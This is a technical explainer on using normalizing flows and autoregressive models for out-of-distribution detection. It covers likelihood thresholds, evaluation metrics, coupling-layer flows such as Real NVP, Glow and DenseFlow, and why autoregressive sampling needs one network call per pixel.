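# Normalizing flows for out-of-distribution detection and the sampling cost of autoregressive models

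## What out-of-distribution detection asks of a density model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different process than the one that produced a machine-learning system's training data. These are called OOD inputs, or outliers, while inputs from the training process are called in-distribution inputs, or inliers. Detection is needed because a neural network returns an answer for any input. A classifier with ten classes divides its probability among those ten even when the picture shows none of them, and it often assigns nearly all of the probability to one class.

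Some detectors use a density model, a generative model that estimates how probable each possible input is under the process that produced the training data. Two kinds of neural network can compute this estimate exactly. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps data to simple noise. An autoregressive model predicts each element of an input, such as a pixel or a piece of a word, from the elements before it. Both can also generate new inputs, but most flows produce an image in one pass, while an autoregressive model needs one step per element. This difference matters little if the detector only scores inputs, but a great deal if it is trained with generated examples.

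### Two examples

Suppose a car's camera system uses a classifier trained on images of cars and trucks, and a deer steps onto the road. The classifier has no class for deer, so it has to label the animal a car or a truck. A density model trained on the same images should give the deer a low density, and the system could then brake or hand over control instead of trusting the label. The master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) uses cars, trucks and a deer to illustrate this approach.

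In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to tell normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp) in a hospital collection of more than 2,300 participants. The network correctly classified 80.5% of two-second segments from people it had not seen. The researchers then made outliers by resampling the same segments from 100 to 200 measurements per second and cropping them to the old length, so that the network received one second of brain activity stretched over the space of two. Such mismatches are common in practice. On an even mix of originals and altered copies, accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the altered half, not much better than chance. The altered segments count as outliers because the process that produced the data had changed,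 even though the patients had not.

Bomatter and Gouk then added a detector built on a flow (though not on its raw likelihood) and set its threshold to raise a false alarm on 1% of inliers. It passed 49.5% of the mixed set to the classifier, whose accuracy on those segments was 80.7%. When they instead rejected the segments on which the classifier was least confident, accuracy reached only 69.3%, although this discarded more than a tenth of the data. Low confidence indicates that an input is near the border between two known classes, but an unfamiliar input can be far from any border. Confidence-based detectors do score well on the usual image benchmarks. Bomatter and Gouk suspect this is partly because those benchmarks often allow outliers into training, and partly because their outliers are mostly new kinds of object, with few changes in how the data were recorded.

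### Scoring by likelihood

The classical argument for using a density dates from 1994. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* treated novel input as an important source of error in networks already in routine use. It proposed a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) restates the reasoning. A classifier probably saw too few examples in a region of low density to decide reliably there, so the system should refuse to predict. Also in 1994, Roberts and Tarassenko applied much the same idea to medicine in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. They fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to "normal" signals and used a novelty threshold to detect epileptic seizures.

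The recipe has changed little since:

1. Fit a density p(x) to the inliers.
2. Compute log p(x) for a validation set of inliers that played no part in the fitting.
3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, and find the threshold k that leaves that share of the validation set below it. With 10,000 validation inputs and a rate of 1%, 100 of them fall below k.
4. In use, flag every input with log p(x) < k.

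How closely the false-alarm rate matches its target depends on how closely the validation set resembles later inliers. In the EEG study, the target was 1%, but the rate on new participants was 1.5%.

The method needs no examples of outliers, which suits settings where nobody can list in advance what might go wrong. Some detectors do train on stand-ins for outliers. The method also needs no class labels, and *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) adds that its performance does not depend on how many classes the classifier has.

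Density models are also attractive mathematically because a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so a model cannot give every input a high score. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) sets out this argument and its limit, which is that the constraint fixes the total but not where the density goes. The best possible fit to the training images would put all the density on them and none on new images from the same source. Real flows fit far less closely, and the network's design determines where the remaining density goes. Some of it can fall on outliers, which is why *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) denies that generative models are a principled solution.

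Even a perfect density model would miss some outliers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat detection as a statistical test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x came from the training distribution, and the test rejects it when log p(x) falls below a threshold k. They prove that for practically any score, even one computed from the true p(x), there is some outlier process against which the test does no better than guessing. Anyone who claims that a detector works therefore has to specify which outliers it detects. For example, suppose the training process rolls a fair die and the outlier process always produces a four. A four has probability 1/6 under the training distribution whichever process produced it, so no threshold on that probability can separate the two.

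### Measuring a detector

Most studies evaluate a detector on a labelled mixture of inliers and outliers, using three common measures. The table ranks ten invented inputs, four of them outliers, by log-likelihood, with the most suspicious first. Each row gives the result of flagging that input and every input above it.

| Rank | log p(x) | Input | Outliers caught | Inliers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
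| 1 | −98 | outlier | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | −91 | inlier | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | −88 | outlier | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 4 | −83 | outlier | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 5 | −79 | inlier | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 6 | −76 | inlier | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 7 | −71 | outlier | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 8 | −70 | inlier | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 9 | −66 | inlier | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| 10 | −62 | inlier | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers flagged as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random inlier gets a higher likelihood than a random outlier. Here the inlier has the higher likelihood in 19 of the 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that outliers tend to get higher likelihoods than inliers. On real data, AUROC can be near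 either extreme. For raw log-likelihood, Bomatter and Gouk measured 0.950 on EEGs with a changed reference electrode and 0.016 on EEGs from which they had filtered the activity above 15 Hz.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers, and average precision (AP) is its mean over the ranks at which an outlier appears. In the table, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, so AP is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, AP depends on how rare outliers are. Replacing each inlier in the table with ten inliers of the same score leaves AUROC at 0.79 but lowers AP to 0.38. For a detector that monitors a road, where nearly everything is familiar, the lower figure is closer to what an operator would experience.

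FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. With only four outliers, the threshold has to catch all four, which also flags three of the six inliers, so FPR95 is 50%. Many papers, including *AP-OOD* (2026), instead set the threshold so that 95% of inliers pass. The corresponding error rate is the share of outliers that also pass, which is 75% in the table. Both quantities are called FPR95, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

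### Maximum likelihood and bits per dimension

Density models of this kind learn by maximum likelihood. Training adjusts the parameters θ to raise the average log-likelihood of the N training inputs, (1/N) Σ log p(xₙ; θ). Nalisnick and colleagues give the standard justification. If p* is the true distribution of the data and H[p*] its entropy, then

KL[p* ‖ p] ≈ −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ; θ) − H[p*],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the truth. The entropy does not depend on θ, so raising the average log-likelihood is the same as closing the gap.

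Maximum likelihood penalizes a model severely for assigning almost no density to a training example, but only indirectly for assigning density where there are no data. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show the effect in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* by fitting a single round Gaussian to data drawn from a mixture of several. Maximum likelihood stretches the Gaussian over all the clusters and the empty space between them, while two other objectives fit it to just one cluster. The stretched Gaussian gives few inliers a density near zero, but it is a problem for detection because it also gives a fairly high density to outliers that fall between the clusters.

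The log-likelihood of an image grows with the number of pixels, so papers usually report its negative (the negative log-likelihood, NLL) per dimension and in bits:

bits per dimension = NLL / (D ln 2)

NLL is in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, and D is the number of values in the input. Lower bits per dimension are better. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so one bit per dimension corresponds to about 2,129 nats. Published models often differ by about 0.01 bits per dimension, which is about 21.3 nats, or a factor of nearly two billion in the density of a single image. *MixerFlow* (English, Kirchler and Lippert, 2023) compares seven flows on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and reports scores from 3.46 to 3.51.

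The unit can also be read as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values needs 8 bits. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports 8.00 for this uniform model and 4.70 for a multivariate Gaussian on CIFAR-10.

Density, unlike probability, changes with the scale of the data. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–256 to 0–1 raises the density by a factor of 256 in every dimension, which lowers the score by 8 bits without improving the model. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) derives a correction that adds those bits back for a flow that works on rescaled pixels. *Towards foundational LiDAR world models with efficient latent flow matching* (2025), a paper on predicting laser scans for driving, uses the formula above, but its D is the number of dimensions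 in a compressed representation, so its figures are not comparable with those for raw data.

Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous density can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood on such data by placing ever narrower spikes on those numbers. Dequantization prevents this by adding random noise, usually uniform between 0 and 1, to every value. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-likelihood is then a lower bound on that of a proper discrete model. *Flow++* (Ho, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a second flow to learn the shape of the noise, because a smooth network has trouble spreading density evenly over the small cubes that uniform noise fills. Since the noise is redrawn on every pass, a flow gives the same image a slightly different score each time.

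### Which generative models supply a likelihood

A flow computes an exact log-density from the noise that the input maps to and how much the map stretches or squeezes space around the input. An autoregressive model also computes an exact likelihood, by multiplying its successive predictions. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates data from hidden variables. Finding p(x) would require integrating over all of those variables, so a VAE computes a lower bound instead. An energy-based model gives each input an unnormalized score, because the constant that would make the scores integrate to one is generally too hard to compute. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce samples that a second network mistakes for real data, and it provides no likelihood.

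A threshold detector depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not strictly need exact likelihoods. The constant missing from an energy-based model is the same for every input and does not change the order. The gap between a VAE's bound and the true likelihood varies between inputs, so it can change the order. Exact likelihoods matter more for training and comparing models. A flow or an autoregressive model can maximize the likelihood itself during training, and its bits per dimension on held-out data measure its fit directly.

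## How a normalizing flow scores an input and draws a sample

To score an input x, a normalizing flow applies its invertible function f to get z = f(x), the latent representation of x. It then takes the density of z under the noise distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and corrects it for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. To generate a new input, the flow draws z from the noise distribution and computes x = f⁻¹(z). *Normalizing Flows* (Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker, 2019) calls the mapping from x to z the normalizing direction, because it turns irregular data into regular noise, and the mapping from z to x the generative direction.

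### The change-of-variables formula

The correction follows from the fact that a mapping moves probability around without creating or destroying any. Suppose that x is a single number and that f is increasing. Take a small interval of width dx around x. The function maps it to an interval of width dz = f′(x) dx around z. Since x lies in the first interval exactly when z lies in the second, both intervals hold the same probability:

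p(x) dx = p_Z(z) dz

Here p is the density of the data under the model and p_Z the density of the noise. Dividing by dx gives

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |f′(x)|

where the absolute value covers decreasing functions. If f doubles distances near x, probability that occupies a width of 0.02 in the noise occupies only 0.01 in the data, so the data density is twice the noise density.

With D dimensions, small volumes replace small intervals. The Jacobian J(x) is the D × D matrix of partial derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f changes the volume of a tiny region around x. In logarithms, the formula becomes

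log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The last term, the log-determinant, penalizes the flow for contracting space, as Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) explain in *NICE*. Without it, training could raise the score of every input by squeezing all of space towards the peak of the Gaussian, whatever the data looked like.

A flow usually chains many simple invertible layers. The chain is itself invertible, and its log-determinant is the sum of the layers' log-determinants. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, note that maximum-likelihood training needs only f and its log-determinant. Researchers can therefore train a flow whose inverse is slow to compute, though drawing samples from it will be slow.

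The main obstacle is computing the determinant. For a general D × D matrix, both the determinant and the inverse take on the order of D³ operations. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels (D = 3,072), the Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries, and its determinant takes roughly 29 billion operations per layer for each training image. Doubling the side of the image multiplies the number of operations by 64. Practical flows avoid this computation by using layers whose Jacobian is triangular, with only zeros on one side of the diagonal. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries.

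### The affine coupling layer

The affine coupling layer has a triangular Jacobian by design. It is the building block of Real NVP, a flow that Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016) presented in *Density estimation using Real NVP*. The initials stand for "non-volume preserving". In the notation of Kirichenko and colleagues, the layer works as follows:

1. Split the input x into two parts, x_a and x_b.
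2. Feed x_a to a neural network, which returns a scale s and a shift t for each element of x_b.
3. Copy the first part unchanged: z_a = x_a.
4. Transform the second part element by element: z_b = (x_b + t) · exp(s).

Dinh and colleagues multiply first and add the shift afterwards, which describes the same set of functions.

To see why the Jacobian is triangular, list the elements of x_a first. Each element of z_a depends only on its own copy in x_a, which puts ones on the diagonal and zeros to their right. Each element of z_b depends on just one element of x_b, with slope exp(s), and on x_a through the network. The derivatives of the network fill the lower-left block of the matrix, where they have no effect on the determinant. The diagonal therefore contains only ones and the values exp(sᵢ), and

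log |det J| = Σ sᵢ

The layer has already computed every sᵢ, so the log-determinant costs one addition per element.

The inverse is just as cheap. Because z_a equals x_a, feeding z_a to the same network returns the same s and t, and

x_b = z_b · exp(−s) − t

Scoring and sampling both run the network forwards, so it does not have to be invertible and can be as deep and complicated as the designer likes.

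Take the two-dimensional input x = (1, 3) and leave the first element untouched. Suppose that the network, given 1, returns t = −2 and s = ln 2. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = (3 − 2) × 2 = 2, so z = (1, 2). The log-density of z under a standard Gaussian is −ln(2π) − (1² + 2²)/2 = −1.838 − 2.5. Adding the log-determinant, ln 2 = 0.693, gives

log p(x) = −1.838 − 2.5 + 0.693 = −3.645

To invert the layer, we feed z₁ = 1 to the network, which again returns t = −2 and s = ln 2. Then x₂ = 2/2 + 2 = 3, which recovers x = (1, 3). Sampling uses the same calculation, starting from a z drawn at random.

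The example also shows that one layer makes the second element Gaussian given the first. When the first element is 1, the second is z₂/2 + 2, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. In the input (1, 3), the second element is two standard deviations above that mean. The input (1, 2), whose second element is at the mean, would score −1.645.

A single coupling layer leaves x_a unchanged, so a flow stacks several and swaps the roles of the two parts between layers. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio found that at least three layers are needed for every element to influence every other. A stack of coupling layers still needs only one pass through the network to score an input and one to generate a sample. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* treats the coupling layer as a special case of an autoregressive flow. In general, the layers of an autoregressive flow transform each element using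 all the earlier ones, so they need D passes in one of the two directions.

### NICE, Real NVP and Glow

NICE, the 2014 forerunner of Real NVP, used coupling layers with a shift but no scale. This makes every s zero and the determinant exactly one, so the layers can deform space but not change volumes. To allow volume changes, Dinh and colleagues added a final layer that multiplies each dimension by its own learned constant. They split the inputs into odd-numbered and even-numbered elements and used four coupling layers with fully connected networks, which ignore the two-dimensional layout of an image.

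Real NVP added the scale and adapted the flow to images. Its networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position. Each layer uses one of two kinds of mask to select the values it leaves unchanged. A checkerboard mask fixes every other pixel, so each pixel that the layer changes has unchanged neighbours from which the network can compute s and t. A channel mask fixes half of the channels at every position. A colour image has only three channels, so before using channel masks, Real NVP applies a squeeze, which turns each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one position with four times as many channels. An image of 32 × 32 × 3 values becomes a grid of 16 × 16 × 12. Real NVP applies three checkerboard layers, a squeeze and three channel layers, then repeats the pattern at the smaller size.

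After each such round, half of the values leave the flow and are treated directly as Gaussian noise, while the other half continue to the next round. Of 3,072 values, 1,536 enter the second round and 768 the third. This saves computation and memory and gives the early layers their own training signal. When the flow generates an image, it puts the missing noise values back at each scale.

Pixel values are bounded, but a Gaussian covers all real numbers, so Dinh and colleagues passed the pixels through a logit function, which maps a bounded range onto the whole real line. They included the function's effect on volume in the likelihoods they reported.

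Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, simplified the design and dropped the checkerboard masks. Each step of their flow has three layers:

- Actnorm multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. It replaces batch normalization, which works poorly when a processor has room for only one large image at a time.
- An invertible 1 × 1 convolution multiplies the channels at each position by a learned matrix W, which is the same at every position. Real NVP merely reversed the order of the channels between coupling layers, and this matrix can learn a better way of mixing them.
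- An affine coupling layer transforms half of the channels using the other half.

The convolution's determinant is manageable because W is only a c × c matrix, where c is the number of channels. For an h × w grid, the convolution's log-determinant is h · w · log |det W|. After one squeeze of a colour image, W is 12 × 12. The time needed to compute det W grows with c³, and Kingma and Dhariwal reduced this to c by storing W as a product of a permutation matrix and two triangular matrices (an LU decomposition). This made little difference to running time in their experiments because c was small. With all else equal, the learned mixing fit CIFAR-10 better than reversing the channels or shuffling them in a fixed order, and it added about 7% to training time. Glow generated a 256 × 256 image in about 130 milliseconds on a single graphics card.

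Real NVP's coupling layers are also used in industrial-style anomaly detectors that work on features extracted by another network. *PatchFlow* (2026) describes one such detector, DifferNet, which combines coupling layers with the image classifier AlexNet. The paper also criticizes flow-based detectors for slow inference, which it attributes to the complexity of the mapping, so even a single pass through a flow can be slow.

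### DenseFlow and noise padding

An invertible layer must output exactly as many values as it takes in. The network inside a coupling layer can expand its input into hundreds of features, but it has to compress them back into one scale and one shift per transformed value. Stacking more layers adds capacity, but inefficiently. *Densely connected normalizing flows* (Grcić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2021) introduced DenseFlow, which instead widens the flow by adding channels of random noise between its layers.

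Earlier flows had added noise to the input alone. DenseFlow adds it repeatedly, and adjusts it to the image through what Grcić and colleagues call cross-unit coupling. In the simplest case, with two invertible units and one addition of noise, scoring an input x takes five steps:

1. The first unit maps x to z₁ and contributes its log-determinant, log |det J₁|.
2. The model draws noise e from a standard Gaussian with density p*(e).
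3. A network g reads the earlier representation, here x itself, and returns a scale σ and a shift μ. The noise becomes σ · e + μ, which contributes Σ log σ.
4. The model joins z₁ and the adjusted noise into one wider vector. The second unit maps this vector to z₂ and contributes log |det J₂|.
5. The model takes the density of z₂ under a standard Gaussian and subtracts the log-density of the noise it added.

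Together these steps give

log p(x) ≥ log |det J₁| + E[log p_Z(z₂) + log |det J₂| + Σ log σ − log p*(e)]

where E is the average over draws of e. Step 3 is a coupling layer in which z₁ stays untouched and the noise is the part that changes. The scale and shift let the extra channels carry information from earlier in the flow, which plain noise could not do. In a larger model, g reads all the earlier representations, much as a densely connected network gives each layer the outputs of all the layers before it.

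Sampling is simpler than scoring. The model draws z₂, inverts the second unit, discards the noise channels and inverts the first unit. It does not need g, because g affects only the discarded channels. Sampling still takes only one pass. DenseFlow generated 128 images of CIFAR-10 size in 0.96 seconds on one graphics card.

The padding makes DenseFlow's likelihood inexact, though it does not impair sampling. Computing the true density p(x) would require integrating over every possible value of e, and the average of the logarithms is only a lower bound on the logarithm of that integral. The bound would be exact if, for every image, the model's distribution of the noise given the image matched the distribution the noise was drawn from. Drawing more noise makes the estimate of the bound steadier but does not close the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood. Grcić and colleagues used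 one draw per image in training and between 200 and 1,000 in evaluation. With a single draw, they found a standard deviation of about 0.01 bits per dimension for each image. This hardly affects an average over a test set, but it could move an input near the threshold across it. The gap can also change the order of the scores, as it can for a variational autoencoder.

The full model, DenseFlow-74-10, has 74 Glow-like steps in three blocks and adds noise ten channels at a time. The networks in its coupling layers combine densely connected convolutions, which capture local patterns, with a form of self-attention that relates distant parts of the image with little computation. In a smaller version trained on CIFAR-10, the new coupling network alone improved the fit by 0.28 bits per dimension while keeping the likelihood exact. Noise padding with cross-unit coupling then improved it by another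 0.07.

### Sampling patches of different sizes

A convolutional flow trained on images of one size can generate images of another. Its filters work on a grid of any size because none of its learned parameters is tied to a particular pixel. The noise values are independent Gaussians, so an array of any size is valid. To generate an image, the program draws one noise value for each colour value in the image, arranges the noise in grids that match the chosen size, and runs the flow backwards.

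Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, used this to paste artificial outliers of varying size into street scenes. Their flow halves the height and width three times, so each side must be a multiple of 8. They drew side lengths from 64 to 144 pixels in steps of 8. A 64 × 64 patch takes 12,288 noise values and has a coarsest grid of 8 × 8, while a 144 × 144 patch takes 62,208 values and has a coarsest grid of 18 × 18.

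They consider this a distinct advantage over other types of generative model. However, the property comes from convolution, not invertibility. Dinh and colleagues had already used Real NVP to generate images two and ten times as large as those in the training set, an idea they took partly from a similar test on a convolutional GAN. Their enlarged images looked more like a smooth texture made from the training data than a single larger scene. Position affects the filters' output only through effects at the edges of the image, so the flow has little information about where in a scene an object belongs. Flows trained on random crops, which have no fixed layout, gave more consistent results. A texture may well be good enough for a pasted outlier, which only has to look different from its surroundings.

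### The price of invertibility

A flow cannot compress because its input and output have the same dimension. To generate an image, it needs as many noise values as the image has colour values, whereas a GAN can start from a short noise vector. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) explains that if real images occupy only a thin, lower-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values, a flow that starts from a Gaussian filling the whole space will almost certainly assign some density to points off that surface.

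Nearly all flows are also limited because the function f and its inverse are continuous. These functions can bend and stretch a shape but can't change its topology, which includes its number of separate pieces and holes. A Gaussian forms a single piece, while a dataset of cats and trucks may form two. If it does, the flow has to leave a thin bridge of density between them. Inputs on the bridge resemble neither group, yet the model gives them too much density.

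Papamakarios and colleagues prove that a flow can, in principle, produce any sufficiently smooth distribution whose density is positive everywhere. This does not contradict the limit, because the bridge can be extremely thin and still have positive density. But a thinner bridge requires f to distort space more strongly. Suppose that half of a one-dimensional dataset lies below −4 and half above 4. A flow that shrinks distances by a factor of at most 100 can narrow the 8-unit gap between them to 0.08 units in the noise. It has to place that strip near the centre of the Gaussian, with half of the probability on each side, so about 3% of its samples fall in the gap. To reduce this share to one in a million, it would have to shrink the gap by a factor of about 3.2 million.

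*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version. It measures distortion by the bi-Lipschitz constant, the smallest number M such that the map never stretches or shrinks a distance by more than a factor of M. If the noise and the data have different topologies, M must grow without limit as the model approaches the data distribution. The same holds approximately for data whose groups are almost separate. When M is very large, rounding errors can make a flow impossible to invert on a computer, even though the inverse exists mathematically. Reconstructions then deteriorate, and the computed densities become doubtful.

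Designers can limit the distortion, but doing so restricts which distributions the flow can fit. Residual flows, for example, have layers of the form x + G(x), where G is a neural network that needs no split or mask. G must shrink all distances to guarantee that the layer has an inverse, so each layer can stretch a distance by less than a factor of two, as Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invertible Monotone Operators for Normalizing Flows*. A residual flow therefore needs many layers to separate groups that lie far apart. Unlike a coupling flow, it also has to estimate the log-determinant by random sampling and compute the inverse by repeated approximation.

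Cornish and colleagues relaxed the invertibility requirement with a continuously indexed flow, which replaces the single function f with a family of invertible functions and chooses one at random for each sample. Probability left between two groups can then move into one of them. On several benchmarks, a 10-layer residual flow with this change outperformed an ordinary one with 100 layers. As in DenseFlow, the extra randomness means the model gives only a lower bound on the likelihood.

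## How an autoregressive model scores an input and why it samples slowly

An autoregressive model breaks the probability of an input into a series of predictions, one for each element given the elements before it. For an input x with D elements, the chain rule of probability gives

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

The rule is exact for every distribution and every order of the elements. A neural network computes the factors, called conditionals. Each conditional is a distribution over only one element, so the network can easily make it sum to one. The product of the conditionals then sums to one over all possible inputs.

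For a black-and-white image of three pixels, the model might give the first pixel a probability of 0.5 of being white, the second 0.8 if the first is white, and the third 0.9 if the first two are white. The all-white image then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 and a log-likelihood of −1.02. If the third pixel is black instead, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 and the log-likelihood is −3.22.

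Although the chain rule works in any order, a real model may fit the data better in one order than another. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* gives an example with two variables, in which x₂ is Gaussian around zero and x₁ is Gaussian around x₂²/4. A model with Gaussian conditionals fits this distribution perfectly if it starts with x₂, but not if it starts with x₁, because a large x₁ leaves two likely values for x₂, one positive and one negative, and a Gaussian has only one peak.

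### Masking computes every conditional in one pass

The obvious way to score an input is to run the network D times, once for each conditional. Germain, Gregor and colleagues (2015), in *MADE*, needed only one run. They started from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. An ordinary autoencoder can simply copy each element to the output, so its outputs do not form a valid probability distribution. Germain and colleagues removed connections until no output could depend on its own element or a later one:

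1. Number the inputs and outputs from 1 to D.
2. Give each hidden unit a number m between 1 and D − 1.
3. Connect the hidden unit only to inputs 1 to m.
4. Connect output d only to hidden units whose m is smaller than d.

A path from input j to output d must pass through a hidden unit whose number m satisfies j ≤ m < d, so each output depends only on earlier inputs. With three inputs, hidden units numbered 1 use x₁ and feed outputs 2 and 3, while hidden units numbered 2 use x₁ and x₂ and feed output 3. Output 1 has no incoming connections, so it gives the same prediction for every input. The program enforces this by multiplying the network's weights by a mask of zeros and ones, which adds little computation.

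One round of training on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits took about 14 seconds for a masked network with 8,000 hidden units and about 130 seconds for NADE, an earlier autoregressive model, with only 500 hidden units. The two models fit the data almost equally well.

*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* used masked convolutions in a model called PixelCNN. The model predicts pixels in reading order, and its masks zero the filter weights that would cover pixels below the current one or to its right. Within each pixel, it predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both. Each prediction is a list of 256 probabilities, one for each possible value, so PixelCNN assigns true probabilities to whole-number pixel values and does not need dequantization.

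The first PixelCNN had a blind spot. With 3 × 3 filters, the stacked masks could hide up to a quarter of the earlier pixels that the network should have been able to use. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) removed the blind spot with two stacks of convolutions, one for the rows above and one for the current row. The blind spot had made the predictions worse, but the likelihood was still exact, because a prediction that ignores some earlier pixels is still a valid conditional distribution.

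*PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) simplified the treatment of colour. Its network takes only whole earlier pixels as input and returns the parameters for all three colours at once. The expected green value then shifts in proportion to the red value, and the expected blue value in proportion to both, which takes simple arithmetic without running the network again. The paper also replaced the 256 separate probabilities with a mixture of about five smooth bell-shaped curves, rounded to whole numbers. A model with separate probabilities has to learn that 127 and 128 are similar, and it learns to give zero probability to a value that never occurs in training.

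Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use the same principle. In their attention layers, each position receives a weighted combination of information from other positions. Papamakarios and colleagues note that setting the weights on later positions to zero makes such a network autoregressive. This is called causal attention, and it lets a language model score a whole text in one pass.

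### Sampling needs one call per pixel

Masking speeds up scoring because the whole input is available from the start. When the model generates an image, the conditional for the second pixel needs the value of the first, which the model has not drawn yet. Sampling therefore works as follows:

1. Run the network on a blank image and draw the first pixel from its prediction.
2. Write that pixel into the image, run the network again and draw the second pixel.
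3. Repeat until the image is complete.

Each run predicts every pixel, but only the prediction for the next pixel is usable, because later predictions depend on pixels that are still blank. Drawing all the pixels from a single run would ignore how they depend on each other. For example, if half of the training images were entirely black and half entirely white, each pixel would have an even chance of being white, and drawing the pixels independently would produce random speckle.

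Sampling an image from PixelCNN++ takes one network call (one run of the network) per pixel. A model that calls the network separately for red, green and blue needs three times as many calls.

| Image size | Calls, one per pixel | Calls, one per colour value | Inverse passes of a coupling flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 1 |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 1 |
| 216 × 216 | 46,656 | 139,968 | 1 |

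A coupling flow also runs its layers one after another, but the number of layers does not depend on the size of the image. The version of PixelCNN++ for 32 × 32 images has 30 main layers, so the 1,024 calls needed to sample one image run 30,720 layers in sequence. DenseFlow-74-10 runs each of its 74 steps once, although each step contains its own deep network.

*Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2016) reports sampling times on CIFAR-10. On the same graphics card, a PixelCNN took 52 seconds to generate an image and a variational autoencoder took 0.05 seconds. At one call per pixel, each PixelCNN call took about 0.051 seconds, nearly the same time as the autoencoder needed for a whole image. Nearly all of the thousandfold gap therefore came from the number of calls. Kingma and colleagues used the simplest sampling code, which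 runs the full network for every pixel. They expected better code to be considerably faster, but the speedup would be limited because pixels must still be drawn one after another.

Theoretical work has examined whether a better algorithm could avoid sampling elements one at a time. *Parallel Sampling via Autospeculation* (Anari, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) counts the rounds a sampler needs when it can send the model many queries at once in each round. If the model can only predict an element from all the elements before it, as PixelCNN does, no parallel speed-up is possible in general. If the model can predict any element from any subset of the others, the paper's algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows roughly with the square root of n, the number of elements. An earlier paper, *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024), proved that even with such a model, some distributions require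 a number of rounds that grows at least roughly with the cube root of n.

These results describe worst cases and very large n. The square-root bound includes a factor of (log n)³, which is about 330 when n is 1,024, so it does not guarantee any saving for a small image. But real images are more predictable than the worst case, and some methods use that predictability to guess several elements at once.

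### Calls, arithmetic and batches

The number of sequential calls is separate from the total amount of arithmetic. In the simplest sampling code, generating a 32 × 32 image takes 1,024 full passes, so it requires about 1,024 times as much arithmetic as scoring one. Most of this arithmetic is repeated, and storing intermediate results (caching) can reduce the total to roughly that of a single scoring pass. The program still has to make 1,024 calls in order, and with caching each call may be too small to use a graphics card fully. A flow can do more total arithmetic and still finish sooner because it processes all the pixels in parallel.

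Batching means generating several images at once, which uses the card's idle capacity. Suppose a call takes 10 milliseconds whether it handles one image or 64. One image takes 1,024 × 10 milliseconds, or 10.24 seconds. A batch of 64 also takes 10.24 seconds, or 0.16 seconds per image. Throughput rises 64-fold, but the wait for each image is still 10.24 seconds.

High throughput is enough for generating a large stock of images in advance, but it helps less when a program needs new samples before it can continue. Grcić and colleagues, for instance, trained their flow and classifier together and pasted a newly generated patch into the training image at each step. With an autoregressive generator, every step would have to wait for the full sequence of calls.

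### Autoregressive models as flows

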